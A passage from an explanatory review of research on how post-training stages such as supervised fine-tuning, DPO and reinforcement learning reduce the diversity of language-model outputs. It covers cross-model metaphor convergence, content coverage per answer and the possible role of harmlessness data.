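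In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only answers that were good and different from each other. An invented example shows why this can reverse the result.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Good answers | 20 | 80 |
| Different good answers | 18 | 40 |
| Share of good answers that are different | 90% | 50% |

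The tuned model repeats itself more but gives the user more than twice as many usable ideas. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in programming tasks. In creative writing, models with preference training also produced more varied work than base models once quality was taken into account, though an AI judge rated both the quality and the similarity of the stories.

### Which stage makes answers converge

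Liu blames DPO for the homogenization, but in Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of clusters by about as much. The average fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO, while the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 0% to 1.5% and then to 4%. The change at the DPO stage was also far smaller than the formula predicts for two competing answers, even though the developers had set β to 0.1. In Tulu 3, another open model, only 0.5% of questions had a single cluster at the end of training.

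Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. Think reasons at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows how much the answers' variety of meaning changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

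| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct had the same kinds of training but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since Think was trained on answers from only two other models and Instruct on a broader mixture. However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its −38 partly reflects a recovery from an earlier loss.

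RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy. Its variants solved between 50% and 61% of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

The researchers also checked how much of the lost variety consisted of errors. On a test of following precise instructions, about 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of the loss there didn't come from eliminating errors. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained. In story writing, Think's vocabulary became much more varied, but its stories became more alike in meaning. An AI judge still preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so readers may get better stories but fewer kinds of them overall.

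Other experiments differ on how much each training stage contributes. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a drop at every stage of OLMo 2's post-training. In the open models that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examines, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop for story writing, and DPO caused a further one.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the convergence begins before any of these stages. In Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, answers to 100 open-ended requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later training made them only slightly more similar. That comparison left out the base models, so the researchers used metaphors to test where the similarity came from.

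They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. The model still developed favourite images for most of those topics. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again:

- If the added image was already the model's favourite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors.
- If it had been the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
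- If it was an implausible food image, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model did not pick it up, and usually kept its old favourite.

The model did eventually learn the sandwich metaphor after five to seven repetitions. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new preference, but it strengthens an existing one much more easily.

Fortier and colleagues made base models' metaphors much more alike without any training, by putting "Sure! Happy to help." before the text that the models had to complete. This is good evidence that post-training can bring out tendencies that the base model already has. But base models' training data may include many AI assistants' answers from the web, and Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instruction data before post-training. Some of the convergence in base models could therefore come from older tuned models.

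Even so, some studies suggest that post-training reduces variety. Fortier and colleagues cite West and Potts (2025), who found that tuned models did worse than base models at tasks that call for unpredictable answers, such as random generation and creative writing. They also cite Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), who found less conceptual diversity in tuned models, for example in the colours they associated with words.

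Jain and colleagues measured functional diversity, or whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different for the task. In their tests, AI judges given instructions for each type of task agreed with people about such differences better than vocabulary-based measures did. More reassuringly, functional diversity did not necessarily collapse during DPO or reinforcement learning in their preliminary experiments. But the training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model that may already have lost much of its variety.

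Much of the disagreement comes from which model a study starts with. Studies that start with a base model will usually find a large loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while those that start with a tuned model may find little further loss. The best reading is that base models already favour certain answers, fine-tuning makes those answers much more frequent, and preference training increases this effect by an amount that depends on the training method.

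### Different models, same answer

The metaphor experiment also gives some evidence of similarity across models. These are the favourite images of three base models after the assistant-style opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
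| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

Three organisations trained these models, yet all three compare doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. None of the models had been through post-training, so their similarity can be explained without a company's harmlessness training. Human writers also often compare time to a river. Five topics are too few to show how similar models are in general.

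### Measuring the content of one answer

A model's answers can become less varied without each one containing less information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested more directly whether individual answers lose content, using the 7B version of Llama 2. They sampled five answers from the base model for each question and had GPT-4 rate how much of each answer's information also appeared in one answer from the chat model. GPT-4 also rated how helpful the base answers were.

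Base answers that contained information the chat model had left out were usually unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of computer data. A single chat answer often covered useful points scattered over several base answers. The chat model had therefore become more repetitive, but each of its answers contained more information.

This is evidence against the complaint that tuned models say less, especially since Llama 2-Chat had extensive safety training. But the base model is a weak baseline. Lake and colleagues also gave it three sample questions with answers, which made it respond much more like an assistant without changing its weights. Its answers improved greatly, and the chat model covered even more of their content. This is closer to a comparison with a helpful-only model, although a real helpful-only model might have been able to say more.

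The coverage score also ignores length. On controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's. They could easily contain more information in total but less per sentence, and a reader who complains of padding would notice the drop per sentence.

The chat model also presented both sides of the controversial questions more often, while the base model mostly answered yes or no. Lake and colleagues count this as a gain in Overton pluralism. Presenting both sides can be an improvement when experts disagree, but one of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A balanced answer to that question contains more views but is less useful than "no".

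Few other direct measures of content exist. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores how many human perspectives a single answer covers, which would reward the balanced answer about the Ark if somebody had listed both views. The Chinese dilemma benchmark counts points about responsibility and feasibility, which is closer to what a person asking for advice needs. Counting names, dates and figures in news reports is also closer, provided someone checks that they are true. A good measure would count correct and relevant points, both per answer and per hundred words, and record separately whether the answer reaches a verdict.

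### The part that harmlessness training plays

These comparisons mostly vary the training stage, the recipe or the model rather than the safety data alone, so we can't use them to measure how much harmlessness training contributes. Safety data aren't necessary for narrowing, though. Zephyr's answers became somewhat less varied after a DPO stage that used UltraFeedback, which focuses on following instructions and telling the truth.

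The results for Olmo 3 Instruct are harder to interpret. The two stages where it lost the most variety both included safety prompts and answers written by other models, and Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the prompts and the answers separately.

Refusals are the clearest case in which safety data could make answers uniform. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Safety responses written for each prompt did not converge on one fixed text in the same way, so the uniformity seems to depend on how repetitive the training answers are. It need not spread to answers to harmless requests, such as advice about faded paint.

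Rios-Sialer (2026) writes in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that how to make AI safe without making it more uniform "remains understudied". To measure how much harmlessness data contribute to blandness, researchers could ask the tenant's question ten times of each of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on those data. If the data make answers blander, the model trained on them should give fewer distinct answers, or fewer answers with a verdict, a reason and a next step. The researchers should report these two results separately.
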